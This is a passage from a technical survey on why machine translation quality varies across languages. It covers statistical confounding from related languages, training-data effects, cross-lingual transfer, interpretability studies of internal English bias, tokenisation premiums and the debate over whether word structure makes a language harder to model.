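Standard significance tests assume that each language is a separate piece of evidence, but Spanish, Portuguese, Catalan and Italian are not separate in this sense. They inherited similar grammar and vocabulary from Latin, are spoken near one another, and all have a good deal of digital text. If a model translates all four well, that is closer to one success than to four. Anthropologists and linguists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in the 1880s about comparisons between societies. *Phylogenetic typology* (2021) points out that contact between neighbouring languages has the same effect as common descent.

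A standard formula shows how much evidence can be lost. If n languages fall into families of m members each, and scores within a family have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent cases is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 50 languages fall into ten families of five, with a within-family correlation of ρ = 0.5, they are equivalent to 50/3, or about 17, independent languages. A correlation between distance and quality would then have to exceed about 0.48 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.28 for 50 independent languages. Several of the correlations in earlier studies fall between those two values.

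The simplest remedy is to use one language from each family, though this throws away most of the data. A better one is a hierarchical model, which *Computational Typology* (2025) explains with an example from word structure. The model gives each language a value with two parts, one shared by its whole family and one specific to that language. A language without known relatives, such as Basque, counts as its own family. In the example, the use of prefixes or suffixes correlated across families with the position of adpositions, but it was unclear from the model whether they also correlated within families.

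Neither Lin's nor Hirak's regressions include such a family component, and adding one would be harder for some distances than for others. Every Turkic and Dravidian language has a genetic distance of 1 from English, so a family component would absorb the differences between families and leave genetic distance to explain only the variation within Indo-European. Syntactic distance is more promising, because languages in the same family can differ in grammar. If models translated Hindi and its verb-final relatives worse than other Indo-European languages with similar amounts of text, membership in the Indo-European family could not be the reason, though membership in a smaller branch still could be.

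### Controlling for too little or too much

A regression can control only for variables that have been measured, and nobody outside the companies that built these models knows exactly how much text in each language the models were trained on. Hirak and colleagues tried to reconstruct the figures for NLLB-200 but gave up because too many details were missing. They instead used the amount of text in GlotCC, a web corpus, which they call a very rough substitute. NLLB-200 was trained mostly on parallel text, and the amount of ordinary web text in a language is an imperfect guide to the amount of parallel text, as Burkert and colleagues note for Maltese.

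Errors of this kind leave some confounding behind. Suppose that translation quality depends only on the true amount of training data, that this amount has a correlation of −0.7 with distance, and that the size of the web text accounts for 60% of its variation. With no control for data, the standardised coefficient for distance is −0.7. With a control for web text, it is still −0.4, which would look like evidence that distance matters even after controlling for data. The small genetic effect for NLLB-200 could be a false effect of this kind.

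Controlling for training data can also remove part of the real effect of language distance. A language's difference from English may be one reason developers have so little text in it. Software that identifies languages, filters out bad pages and matches sentences with their translations may work less well on languages unlike the ones its developers had in mind. Distance would then harm translation partly by reducing the usable data. A regression that holds data fixed measures only the harm that distance does with a given amount of data. That is the right figure for an engineer deciding whether more text would help, but it understates the total disadvantage of being unlike English.

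The other controls can also absorb part of the effect of language distance. Related languages often share a script, so in an equation that includes script, the coefficient for genetic distance reflects only what script doesn't explain. Tower+ officially supports mostly European languages, so controlling for official support removes some of the disadvantage of languages far from English. This may help explain why genetic distance appears to have no effect.

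The amount of training data is partly a result of translation quality. Developers often enlarge their training sets through back-translation, in which a model translates ordinary text, and this yields more usable text for languages that models already translate well. A regression that treats the amount of data purely as a cause of quality would therefore exaggerate the effect of data. Missing records of back-translated text were one reason Hirak's team could not reconstruct NLLB-200's data.

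### Training on equal amounts of text

Researchers can largely separate the effect of language distance from that of training data by training their own models on the same text in every language. Ploeger and colleagues did this for eight European languages and found that genetic and syntactic similarity still predicted which pairs were difficult. Uneven data cannot explain that result, so their experiment is the clearest evidence that distance has an effect of its own in neural translation.

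The other two experiments with nearly equal data had conflicting results. Birch and colleagues found that relatedness and reordering predicted quality, while Bugliarello and colleagues, who measured cross-mutual information, found no significant effect of distance. All three experiments used European languages, so they can't show how large the effect would be for Tamil or Yoruba. Each system was also trained on only one language pair, so the results don't reflect the transfer and interference that occur in a multilingual model.

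It is also not obvious what "equal amounts" of data means across languages. In the usual text encoding, an English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two and a Chinese character three, so a gigabyte of text holds different amounts of content in different languages. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux, 2025) argues that counts of characters, words and tokens have similar faults, because they depend on how a language builds words and how software splits them. Turkish needs fewer words than English for the same message, so a million Turkish words contain more information than a million English words. Counting sentences is somewhat better, and the best solution is parallel text, in which every language has the same content.

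Poelman and colleagues discuss a case in which the unit used to measure training data changed the conclusion. Earlier research had found that language models predict text less well in agglutinative languages, such as Turkish, than in fusional ones, such as Spanish. Catherine Arnett and Benjamin Bergen compared models whose training data had been adjusted for the number of bytes each language needs to express the same content. A language that needs three times as many bytes as English got 30 megabytes of text for every 10 of English. With this adjustment, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.077), and Arnett and Bergen attributed the original gap to unequal data. Poelman and colleagues doubt that the comparison can support this explanation, because each model split text into tokens in its own way, which affects how predictable the text appears to be. A *p*-value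 just above 0.05 is also weak evidence that no gap exists.

*The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* reviews a wide range of studies and reaches a view similar to Arnett and Bergen's. It concludes that gaps between languages often shrink when researchers equalise data, encoding and the way words are split, and that few gaps arise because a language is inherently difficult. Most of that evidence, though, concerns how well models predict text in one language, while translation involves two. The review accepts that structural differences between languages can cause interference, but argues that engineers could reduce it by designing models differently.

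### The subject of the training text

A model can train on the same number of sentences in two languages and still be much better prepared for a test in one than in the other. Khiu, Toossi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Machine Translation Performance on Low-Resource Languages*, analysed experiments with mBART, an encoder-decoder model already trained on text in many languages. In these experiments, mBART was trained further to translate from English into Hindi, Gujarati, Kannada, Sinhala or Tamil. The training text came either from the Bible or from news and government documents, and ranged from 1,000 to 50,000 sentence pairs. The tests used both kinds of text, as well as the FLORES benchmark.

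These are the spBLEU scores for Sinhala and Tamil with 25,000 training pairs. spBLEU is a version of BLEU that counts matching tokens instead of whole words.

| Training text | Government test | Bible test | FLORES test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhala, government | 47.0 | 1.2 | 11.3 |
| Sinhala, Bible | 0.9 | 38.5 | 1.9 |
| Tamil, government | 38.2 | 1.3 | 9.0 |
| Tamil, Bible | 0.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 |

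Sinhala and Tamil belong to different families, but these scores vary far less with the language than with the text. A larger training set did not make up for text on the wrong subject. A model trained on 1,000 pairs of Sinhala government sentences scored 21.7 on the government test, while one trained on 25,000 Bible pairs scored 0.9.

Khiu and colleagues measured the mismatch with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two collections of text use each word at the same rate and rises as their word frequencies differ more. Across all the experiments, this divergence had a correlation of −0.92 with translation quality, compared with 0.25 for the number of training sentences and between −0.09 and 0.04 for URIEL's distances.

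The quantity of training data matters a great deal once the subject is fixed. On the Sinhala government test, the score rose from 21.7 with 1,000 government pairs to 49.5 with 50,000. Quantity's overall correlation with the score is low because whether the training text matches the test has a much larger effect. The experiments could hardly have detected an effect of distance, because the five languages are almost equally far from English. Their genetic distances are all 0.90 or 1.00, and their syntactic distances lie between 0.59 and 0.78. Khiu and colleagues also make this point about distance.

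The study does establish that the subject of the training text is another confounder. German has a great deal of training text on the subjects that FLORES+ covers, such as news and travel, while a language represented mainly by a Bible translation has almost none. A regression that counts sentences gives a Bible verse the same weight as a news report, even though the news report is closer to the test material. The regression may therefore attribute to language distance some of the disadvantage caused by this difference in subject.

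## How do related languages help a model translate?

How well a model translates a language depends partly on the amount of text in that language and partly on what the model learns from text in other languages. The sentence about the teacher and the letter shows why some languages help more than others. The Tamil version is written here in Latin letters.

| Language | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Portuguese | O professor não leu a carta. |
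| Galician | O profesor non leu a carta. |
| Tamil | Āciriyar kaṭitattaip paṭikkavillai. (teacher letter-OBJECT read-not) |

Suppose a model trains on Portuguese sentences paired with their English translations. If *carta* is a single token, it has the same starting vector in every language. Whenever the model fails to translate it as "letter", training adjusts that vector and the parameters that process it. When *carta* later appears in a Galician sentence, the model uses the same vector and parameters, so it needs few Galician examples to get the word right. Cognates, words of common origin, can help even if their spelling differs slightly, because they may share some word pieces, as Portuguese *professor* and Galician *profesor* may.

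Similar word order helps too. Portuguese and Galician both put "not" before the verb and the object after it, so parameters trained to identify these parts in one language also work for the other. Tamil shares neither vocabulary nor word order with Portuguese, but Portuguese text can still improve the model's translations from Tamil, mainly by training more general abilities, such as writing fluent English.

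Models that share no parameters seem to develop similar internal representations when they are trained on similar languages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* reports a similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.81 between English and French models and 0.64 between Chinese and Arabic models. Sharing parameters should therefore work better between English and French than between Chinese and Arabic.

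### Two small languages

*Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (Stap, 2025) measured how much small languages gain in this way. Stap trained one encoder-decoder model on TED talk transcripts in 116 directions to and from English, and compared it with models that each learned a single language pair. Stap tested the models on translating FLORES sentences into English, so the target language was always the same.

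Galician had 9,900 training sentences and Tamil 5,100, both far too few for a useful system. The single-pair models for the 12 smallest languages averaged only 1.2 BLEU. Training on all the languages together raised the score by 16.8 points for Galician, 3.6 for Tamil, and 20.1 for Bosnian, a close relative of Serbian. Joint training also gives the model much more English text to learn from, but every source language benefits from that, so it can't explain why Galician gained so much more than Tamil.

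### Effective training data

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, turned this idea into a formula, based on 774 training runs with models of up to 8 billion parameters. The formula predicts a model's loss in one language, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_eff^β

N is the number of parameters, and E, A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results. D_eff is the effective amount of training data:

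D_eff = S(D_own) + Σ τᵢ · S(Dᵢ) + τ_other · S(D_other)

The first term is text in the language itself. The second adds text in up to three other languages, each with its own weight τ, and the third adds all remaining text with one common weight. The function S reduces the value of text that the model has already seen.

In an example with invented weights, two languages have 10 million tokens each, and tokens from other languages count at 0.1 if the language is related and 0.001 if it is not. The first language has a relative with 1 billion tokens, and unrelated languages add another 10 billion, so its effective data is 10 + 100 + 10 = 120 million tokens. The second has no relative, so all 11 billion outside tokens count at 0.001, and its effective data is 10 + 11 = 21 million tokens. The first language therefore has nearly six times as much effective data, even though both have the same amount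 of their own.

Repeating a small language's own text is a poor substitute. Under the formula for S, U unique tokens can never count for more than U(1 + 1/λ) tokens, however often they are repeated, where λ is another fitted constant. If λ = 0.5, for instance, 10 million tokens can never count for more than 30 million.

Giving a few languages their own weights raised the formula's *R*² from 0.66 to 0.82 on language mixtures that Longpre and colleagues had not used to fit it. However, these were the languages that most often appeared together with the language in question, which were not always its closest relatives. Also, the formula predicts loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and a lower loss does not guarantee a proportionally better translation.

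### Which languages help which?

Engineers who want to improve translation of a low-resource language often add training text in a second language, called the transfer language. They used to choose it by intuition, usually from the same family. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested such rules systematically in *Choosing Transfer Languages for Cross-Lingual Learning*. For each of 54 languages from the TED talks, they trained systems to translate it into English, using each of the other 53 in turn as the transfer language, for a total of 2,862 combinations. They then scored how well various rules picked the three best transfer languages, with 100 meaning the right three in the right order.

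| Basis for the choice | Score |
|---|---|
| Shared word pieces | 29.2 |
| Shared words | 28.6 |
| Genetic distance | 24.2 |
| Geographic distance | 15.1 |
| Syntactic distance | 14.8 |
| Featural distance | 10.1 |
| Inventory distance | 8.5 |
| Relative amount of text | 3.7 |
| Phonological distance | 3.0 |
| Trained program using all six distances | 32.6 |
| Trained program using only text statistics | 53.7 |

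Choosing by amount of text alone is nearly useless, since it would recommend the same few large languages every time. But the trained program relied heavily on amount of text in combination with shared vocabulary. Adding the six distances to the text statistics did not improve the program's choices for translation (51.1).

Some of the best partners were unrelated languages. Bengali gained most from Hungarian, Turkish and Vietnamese, while Hindi ranked 27th and Marathi 41st, although both are related to Bengali. Lin and colleagues suggest that Turkish and Hungarian helped many languages partly because they had a lot of text.

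Stap's results support that explanation, because related languages were much better partners once every partner language had the same amount of text. Stap trained Bengali with the five languages that the large model represented most similarly to it, and separately with the five least similar, cutting each partner language to 5,700 sentences. Stap did the same for Belarusian, with 3,900 sentences per partner language.

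| Training languages | Belarusian to English, BLEU | Bengali to English, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| That language alone | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| With the five least similar | 9.4 | 6.2 |
| With the five most similar | 16.2 | 12.9 |
| With all the languages | 24.9 | 19.3 |

The languages that helped Belarusian most were all Slavic, including Russian and Ukrainian. Those that helped Bengali most were Hindi, Marathi and Urdu, along with Mongolian and Armenian. Spanish, Galician, Portuguese, Italian and Norwegian were the least similar to Bengali, and adding them did not help. A related language therefore helps more than an unrelated one with the same amount of text, but an unrelated language with a lot of text can help more than a related one with little.

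This also explains why URIEL's distances had no significant correlation with the gains from joint training in Stap's study (−0.14 to 0.14). A distance does not indicate whether the nearby languages have any text to learn from. Stap's measure combines the similarity of two languages inside the model with how much better the model for the other language translates, and its rank correlation with the gains was 0.77. Without the similarity, the correlation was still 0.56. Part of this correlation is expected, because languages with poor scores have more room to improve.

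Other tasks show a similar pattern. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) finds that when models learn from examples in a prompt, transfer correlates more strongly with how close the languages are inside the model than with their linguistic similarity. This closeness partly reflects the model's training data, so the result does not mean that relatedness is unimportant. For labelling parts of speech, *Untangling the Influence of Typology, Data and Model Architecture* (2025) finds that word overlap and genetic distance matter in every type of model tested, and that individual grammatical features are much more useful than summary distances.

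### Help in one direction only

Longpre and colleagues estimated how much each of 38 languages helps or hinders each of the others. They trained a model on one language for 42 billion tokens and noted its loss. They trained a second model on an equal mix of that language and a partner until it reached the same loss. If this took 84 billion tokens, the score was 0, because the model still needed 42 billion tokens of the original language and the partner had no effect. If it took 63 billion tokens, the score was 0.5, and if it took 105 billion, the score was −0.5. They measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results.

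English was among the five best partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison, French for 16, Spanish for 13 and, more surprisingly, Hebrew for 11. Languages that shared a family or script helped each other more, and script had the larger effect. The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that do not, so a shared script usually reduced the harm rather than producing a benefit. Urdu had negative scores with every other language, including Hindi, whose everyday grammar is nearly the same.

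How much one language helped another barely predicted how much the second helped the first, with a correlation of −0.11 across all pairs. French and Spanish help each other about equally, as do Russian and Ukrainian, but Chinese and Persian do not. Ordinary measures of language distance cannot explain this asymmetry because they give the same distance from Chinese to Persian as from Persian to Chinese.

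### When languages interfere

A negative score indicates interference. A model that translates from English must put the verb before the object for French and after it for Turkish, using the same parameters. A large enough model can learn both orders and switch between them, but each additional pattern uses some of its capacity. In a small model, an adjustment that improves translation into Turkish may make translation into French worse.

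Training one model on many languages tends to lower translation quality for the languages with the most text, because they have the least to gain from the others. In Stap's experiment, the 17 largest languages averaged 18.6 BLEU with their own models and 17.9 with the joint model, and the decline was statistically significant for 15 of them. The joint model had only 93 million parameters, so its capacity was limited.

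Stap also trained a version of the model to represent the same sentence more similarly across source languages. Scores for the smallest languages rose from 9.7 to 11.5 BLEU, while scores for the largest fell from 17.9 to 17.4. Training on the same sentences without the added objective made no significant difference. The experiment gives better evidence than a correlation would that similar internal representations improve translation from small languages, but they may also worsen translation from larger ones.

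Longpre and colleagues found that adding languages makes a model modestly worse at each one unless the model and its training data grow. According to their formula, covering four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them takes 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total. Each language then needs 32% less text than before, because the model also learns from text in the other languages. Total computation rises 3.8-fold, almost in proportion to the number of languages. These figures assume that the model is trained on equal amounts of text in every language and that each language has enough text, which is unrealistic for most low-resource languages.

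### When a relative takes over

A large related language can also make a model write in the wrong language. Ramasethu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Linguistically Related Languages Guide LLM Translation in Low-Resource Settings?*, asked two models to translate from English into Konkani, a language of western India, and into Tunisian Arabic. The models were a translation model with 7 billion parameters and a general model with 8 billion. Without examples, they often drifted into Marathi or Hindi instead of Konkani, and into Modern Standard Arabic instead of Tunisian. Some chrF++ scores were close to 1 out of 100.

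The team then added example translations to the prompt and, in some tests, a translation of the sentence into a larger related language. For Konkani, the examples alone helped a great deal. Adding the Marathi translation raised one model's chrF++ score only from 29.6 to 30.3 and did not raise the other's. For Tunisian Arabic, neither addition made a consistent difference. The Marathi and standard Arabic translations came from an existing parallel collection, and a real user would seldom have such translations. A related language therefore seems to help much more during training than in the prompt, though the test sets had only 200 and 100 sentences.

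### Do models work in English internally?

Because English is useful as a partner language, a model trained mostly on English might translate everything through it. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) examined this possibility in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, using Llama 2, whose training data was about 90% English. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which modifies a vector, and it predicts the next token from the last layer's vector. The researchers also applied this prediction step to the vectors of earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, to see which word the model would write if it stopped there.

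When Llama 2 translated the French word *fleur* into Chinese, the middle layers gave the English word "flower", and the correct 花 appeared only near the end. On average over many words, neither the English nor the Chinese word was likely in the first half of the layers. The probability of the English word then rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it in the last few layers.

Wendler and colleagues prefer the explanation that the middle layers represent concepts instead of words, and that these representations lie closer to English because of the training data. The model could instead be translating into English first and then out of it. The logit lens cannot easily distinguish these explanations because it always returns a token, so even a vector that belongs to no language will look like a word in some language.

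The English bias also depends on the model. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) finds it weakest in Aya-23-35B, the most multilingual of the models examined, and strongest in Gemma-2-27b. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) looks for shared concepts with a different method, activation patching, which copies a vector from one run of the model into another. In one test, the vector came from a German-to-Italian prompt and went into a French-to-Chinese prompt about a different word. The paper concludes that models represent concepts separately from languages.

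In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used patching to find when each kind of information appears. They chose sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the vector at the end of the prompt from the good run into the bad one. As a check, they also copied vectors from good translations of unrelated sentences. If both kinds of vector have the same effect, that effect cannot come from the meaning of the sentence.

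In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, the results came in three stages:

1. Around layers 15 and 16, copying a vector from a run with English output switched most translations into English. A vector from an unrelated sentence worked just as well.
2. At layer 17, vectors from the right sentence began to improve the translation, and those from the wrong sentence made it worse.
3. Target languages other than English mostly took effect at layers 22 to 24.

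Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same order at different depths. The English signal comes before the content and does not depend on it, so it looks more like a default output language than an English translation of the sentence. The copied vectors came from prompts that asked for English, so the switch to English alone does not prove that English is the default. The better evidence is that English took effect much earlier than other languages. Qian and Scherrer changed only one vector at a time, so they could have missed information stored elsewhere.

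### The translation barrier hypothesis

If models first find the right concept and then express it in the target language, a bad translation can result from a failure at either stage. Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* that the second stage is often the cause. They had the 8-billion-parameter versions of Aya-23 and Llama 3.1 translate 400 single words from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into 36 languages, giving 108 language pairs.

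The researchers used the logit lens to check whether an earlier layer had produced a correct answer in any language except the source language. For example, when one model was asked to translate the Spanish word *lento* ("slow") into Uzbek, an earlier layer produced the correct Vietnamese word. If the final answer was wrong but an earlier layer had been right, the researchers attributed the error to conversion into the target language. If no earlier layer had been right, they attributed it to a failure to understand the word. Suppose a model gets 300 of 400 words wrong, and an earlier layer had produced a correct answer for 240 of those 300. Conversion then accounts for 240/300, or 80%, of the errors.

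This stage accounted for more than half of the errors in 65% of the language pairs for Aya-23 and 78% for Llama 3.1. Most of the exceptions were translations into English, which need little or no conversion, or translations from Telugu, whose words Aya-23 often failed to understand. Excluding all pairs into English or from Telugu, the shares were 100% for Aya-23 and 90% for Llama 3.1. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, tested on four pairs, made fewer errors, but conversion still accounted for many of them.

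The results are also evidence against a purely English middle stage. English made up only 31% of the correct answers in Aya-23's earlier layers and 49% in Llama 3.1's. Most of the other correct answers were in high-resource languages.

However, the scoring probably exaggerates the role of conversion. An earlier layer's output counted as correct if it matched an accepted answer in any of 35 languages, while the final answer had to match the list for the target language. Those lists came from Google Translate and varied widely in length. Russian had 12.9 accepted answers per word, Marathi 2.3 and Catalan 1.4. If the Catalan list for "dog" contained only *gos*, a model that wrote *ca*, which is also correct, would appear to have failed at conversion. Greek had only 2.7 answers per word, which may help explain why Aya-23 scored badly in Greek even though it officially supports the language.

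### A barrier of distance or of resources?

Bafna and colleagues did not compare their results with any measure of language distance, but some of their language pairs suggest that resources matter more than distance. Spanish and Catalan are close relatives, yet conversion accounted for 82% of the errors between them in Aya-23, which does not officially support Catalan. Llama 3.1 does not officially support Indonesian, which is unrelated to English, Spanish or Hindi but has plenty of text on the web. The model still converted words into Indonesian much as it did for supported languages.

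These examples are weaker evidence than they seem because the percentages describe the causes of errors, not how many there were. Conversion could cause most of the errors in both Catalan and Marathi even if Catalan had far fewer of them. The short answer lists also affect both languages. A fair test would compare the number of conversion failures in close and distant languages with similar amounts of training text.

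The task also leaves out much of what makes languages distant. A single word has no word order, so the experiment could not detect difficulty caused by syntactic distance, the type of distance most consistently associated with translation quality. To translate a whole sentence into Tamil or Japanese, the model must reorder the sentence as well as find the words.

Qian and Scherrer report that in the patching experiments, which used whole sentences, the effect of a copied vector depended on how different the two target languages were. It switched the output language in up to 44% of translations for Khmer to Chinese and 42% for Khmer to Hindi, but only 12% for Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish and 8% for Ukrainian and Russian. A single vector therefore does little to separate closely related languages, but this doesn't mean they are harder to translate into. With so few pairs, the difference could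 also come from the models handling Khmer poorly.

If models translate through English, distance from English should matter for every language pair. If they use shared concepts, the difficulty of the last stage of translation should depend mainly on how much the model has learned about the target language, from text in that language and its relatives. Galician's large gain from joint training fits the shared-concepts explanation, as does Llama 2's success with unlisted languages that had a close relative in its training data. Neither result rules out translation through English, because all of those translations were into or out of English.

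## Do writing systems, word structure and word order make translation harder?

Most of the languages that models translate badly differ from English in script, word structure or word order. Script affects how software splits text into tokens. Word structure affects how many forms of each word a model must learn, and word order affects what the model must determine first when it generates a translation from left to right.

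### From letters to bytes

UTF-8, the usual text encoding, uses more bytes per character for some scripts than for others. The table shows the word for a letter sent by post.

| Language | Word | Characters | Bytes | Byte premium of the language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | letter | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Turkish | mektup | 6 | 6 | 1.04 |
| Japanese | 手紙 | 2 | 6 | 1.32 |
| Russian | письмо | 6 | 12 | 1.82 |
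| Tamil | கடிதம் | 6 | 18 | 2.73 |
| Georgian | წერილი | 6 | 18 | 4.34 |

The byte premium is the number of bytes a text needs in one language, divided by the number needed for the same content in English. Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, calculated it from parallel sentences. Because English averages about one byte per character, the premium is roughly

(bytes per character) × (characters needed, relative to English)

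Japanese uses three bytes per character but needs few characters, so it takes few extra bytes to express the same content as English. A gigabyte of Georgian text has about as much content as 230 megabytes of English, so dataset sizes in bytes overstate how much Georgian a model has learned from.

Some published premiums look unreliable. Irish has a premium of 1.97 and its close relative Scottish Gaelic 0.99, although both use the Latin alphabet. Badly matched sentences in the parallel text are a likely cause. Burmese has a premium of 5.10 in this data but 3.51 in an earlier measurement on FLORES sentences.

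### From bytes to tokens

Most language models use a vocabulary built by byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts with the 256 possible bytes as tokens. It then finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. In a sample that is mostly English, "t" and "h" merge early into "th", and later "th" and "e" merge into "the". A Georgian character takes three bytes, so it needs two merges to become one token. If the sample has too little Georgian for any of these merges, the word წერილი ("letter") takes 18 tokens, while its English equivalent probably takes one.

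*The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) counted the tokens in professional translations of 1,997 English news sentences. The table shows the token premium, the number of tokens in the translation divided by the number in the English original.

| Language | Gemma 3 | OpenAI o200k | Qwen3 | Mistral Tekken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.09 | 1.26 | 1.03 | 1.40 |
| French | 1.41 | 1.36 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
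| Arabic | 1.52 | 1.43 | 1.66 | 1.30 |
| Basque | 1.67 | 1.61 | 1.89 | 1.54 |
| Hindi | 1.34 | 1.61 | 4.56 | 1.84 |
| Tahitian | 2.22 | 2.08 | 2.34 | 2.27 |
| Khmer | 2.43 | 3.24 | 6.27 | 14.32 |

With Mistral's tokeniser, an average sentence takes 27 tokens in English and about 387 in Khmer. The tokeniser must be splitting Khmer nearly byte by byte, whereas a typical English token covers several letters. Gemma 3's tokeniser uses about 66 tokens in Khmer for every 27 in English, so the Khmer script does not make such high counts inevitable.

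Languages written in the Latin alphabet can also have high premiums. Tahitian marks a consonant with an apostrophe-like sign that breaks up its words, and its premium is above 2 for all four tokenisers. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) finds that Yoruba, which uses Latin letters with many added marks, has a higher premium than Bengali, Hindi, Tamil or Arabic under GPT-4o's tokeniser. The paper also reports a Bengali premium of 1.56 for GPT-4o and about 4.5 for Qwen2.5 and Mistral, and suggests that commercial developers have invested more in multilingual vocabularies than developers of open models. However, Gemma 3 is an open model and has the lowest Hindi premium in the table above.

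A low token count can mean that the tokeniser is losing content. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that Shan, a language of Myanmar, takes 19 times as many tokens as English with the tokeniser of GPT-2 and GPT-3, but fewer than half as many as English with the tokeniser of an older model, Multilingual BERT. The likely reason is that Multilingual BERT replaces a word containing unfamiliar characters with a single "unknown" token, which discards the word's content.

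### Why do token counts differ?

To test how much the mix of languages matters, Serval trained tokenisers on equal amounts of European Parliament text and varied only the proportion of French. A tokeniser trained on English alone needed about 1.82 times as many tokens for French as for English. When French made up a quarter of the text, the ratio fell to 1.17. Raising the proportion from a quarter to three quarters reduced the French tokens by only another 2.3% and increased the English ones by 3.8%. A modest share of a language in the training text therefore removes most of the avoidable extra tokens, at least for a language as similar to English as French.

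Unequal data is not the whole explanation, though. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 monolingual tokenisers across 97 languages. Even with equal vocabulary sizes and 300 megabytes of training text each, the number of tokens needed to encode the same FLORES sentences varied widely between languages. Training on parallel text changed the counts by only about 1%.

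Spaces were one cause of the differences between languages. Most tokenisers don't allow tokens to cross spaces, so every written word takes at least one token. Vietnamese puts a space between syllables, so even a common two-syllable word needs two tokens. The frequency of spaces accounted for about 16% of the variation between languages. Letting tokens cross spaces reduced the differences, as did choosing a separate vocabulary size for each language, but giving every language the same larger vocabulary did not.

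### Does splitting text into more tokens harm translation?

Heavy splitting could harm translation because a longer sequence gives the model more steps at which to make a mistake, and less text fits into its input. The fragments may also mean little by themselves. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* notes that a token can end in the middle of a character, and that unrelated characters can share a token because they have bytes in common.

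Direct evidence that splitting words into more tokens harms translation is weak. When Hirak and colleagues added the average number of tokens per word to their regressions, it had no significant effect on chrF++ for either NLLB-200 or Tower+. But tokens per word is a poor measure, because Turkish words carry more information than English ones and some scripts don't put spaces between words. The regressions also controlled for whether the two languages share a script, which may have accounted for part of the effect.

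A shared script did predict better translation in those regressions, so script may matter more through shared tokens than through the length of the text. Tamasheq, a Berber language of the Sahara, could help test this because people write it in both the Tifinagh and Latin scripts. Its token premium is far lower in Latin letters. If a model also translated the Latin version better, grammar and ancestry could not explain the difference. To attribute it to script, the two versions would have to be equally common in the model's training data. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* reviews studies which found that rewriting a low-resource language in a script the model has seen often can improve results on tasks other than translation.

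### The dispute over word structure

A Turkish verb can take so many combinations of suffixes that most of its forms are rare in any collection of text. Researchers have long suspected that this makes such languages harder to learn. In 2018, Ryan Cotterell and colleagues trained language models on European Parliament debates in 21 languages and found that the models predicted text less well in languages with more inflection, meaning more grammatical forms per word. The difference largely disappeared when they replaced each word with its dictionary form.

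The same group failed to reproduce this result a year later. Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, added 106 Bible translations in 62 languages and used better models. They measured surprisal, the number of bits a model needs to encode a sentence, and separated the content of the sentence from the difficulty of the language:

surprisal of sentence *i* in language *j* = nᵢ · exp(dⱼ) · random variation

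Here nᵢ is the amount of information in the sentence, which is the same in every language, and dⱼ is the language's difficulty. If one language's difficulty is 0.1 higher than another's, its models need about 10% more bits for the same content.

In the parliamentary data, the rank correlation between inflection and difficulty was now only about 0.1, far from significant. Finnish, which has a great many word forms, had become much easier with the better models, and Mielke and colleagues suspect that such outliers produced the earlier correlation. German was the hardest language in both collections.

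For models that used word pieces, the best predictor of difficulty in the Bible data was the number of distinct words in the training text. But languages with more inflection also have more distinct words (the two measures had a correlation of 0.69 in the parliamentary data), so the original claim about inflection could still be right. The translator also matters, since the 11 German Bibles varied in difficulty about two thirds as much as all 106 Bibles did.

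### Arnett and Bergen's three tests

In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2024) analysed 1,989 small models, each trained on one of 252 languages. They confirmed that models of agglutinative languages such as Turkish had higher perplexity than models of fusional languages such as Spanish, even with the same number of training tokens. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each token, so lower is better. Arnett and Bergen then tested three possible causes of this gap.

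The tokeniser might cut words in the wrong places, for instance by splitting "books" into "boo" and "ks" instead of "book" and "s". In a test covering 22 languages, tokenisers cut at the boundary being tested in 66% of the agglutinative words they split and 53% of the fusional ones. The researchers had expected the figure to be lower for agglutinative words.

Agglutinative languages needed only 3.5% more tokens, and token counts did not correlate significantly with perplexity. How evenly the tokenisers used their vocabularies explained a small part of the gap.

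The remaining possibility was unequal training data. This is the test mentioned earlier, in which the gap was no longer significant once each language's training text was adjusted for its byte premium. The models in it, called Goldfish, had an average perplexity of 144 for agglutinative languages and 133 for fusional ones. Arnett and Bergen concluded that no language is harder for a model to learn because of its word structure. (The published test statistic, 1.18, does not match the published *p*-value of 0.077. It would give a *p*-value of about 0.24, so one of the two must be wrong. Neither is significant.)

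### Six confounds

Poelman and colleagues reply that none of the three tests supports its conclusion. They list six factors that a study of word structure must control:

| Factor | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Choice of languages | Only three languages appear in all of Arnett and Bergen's tests, so the results mostly describe different languages. |
| Grouping | Averages hide exceptions. Five fusional languages had better-placed cuts than Turkish did. |
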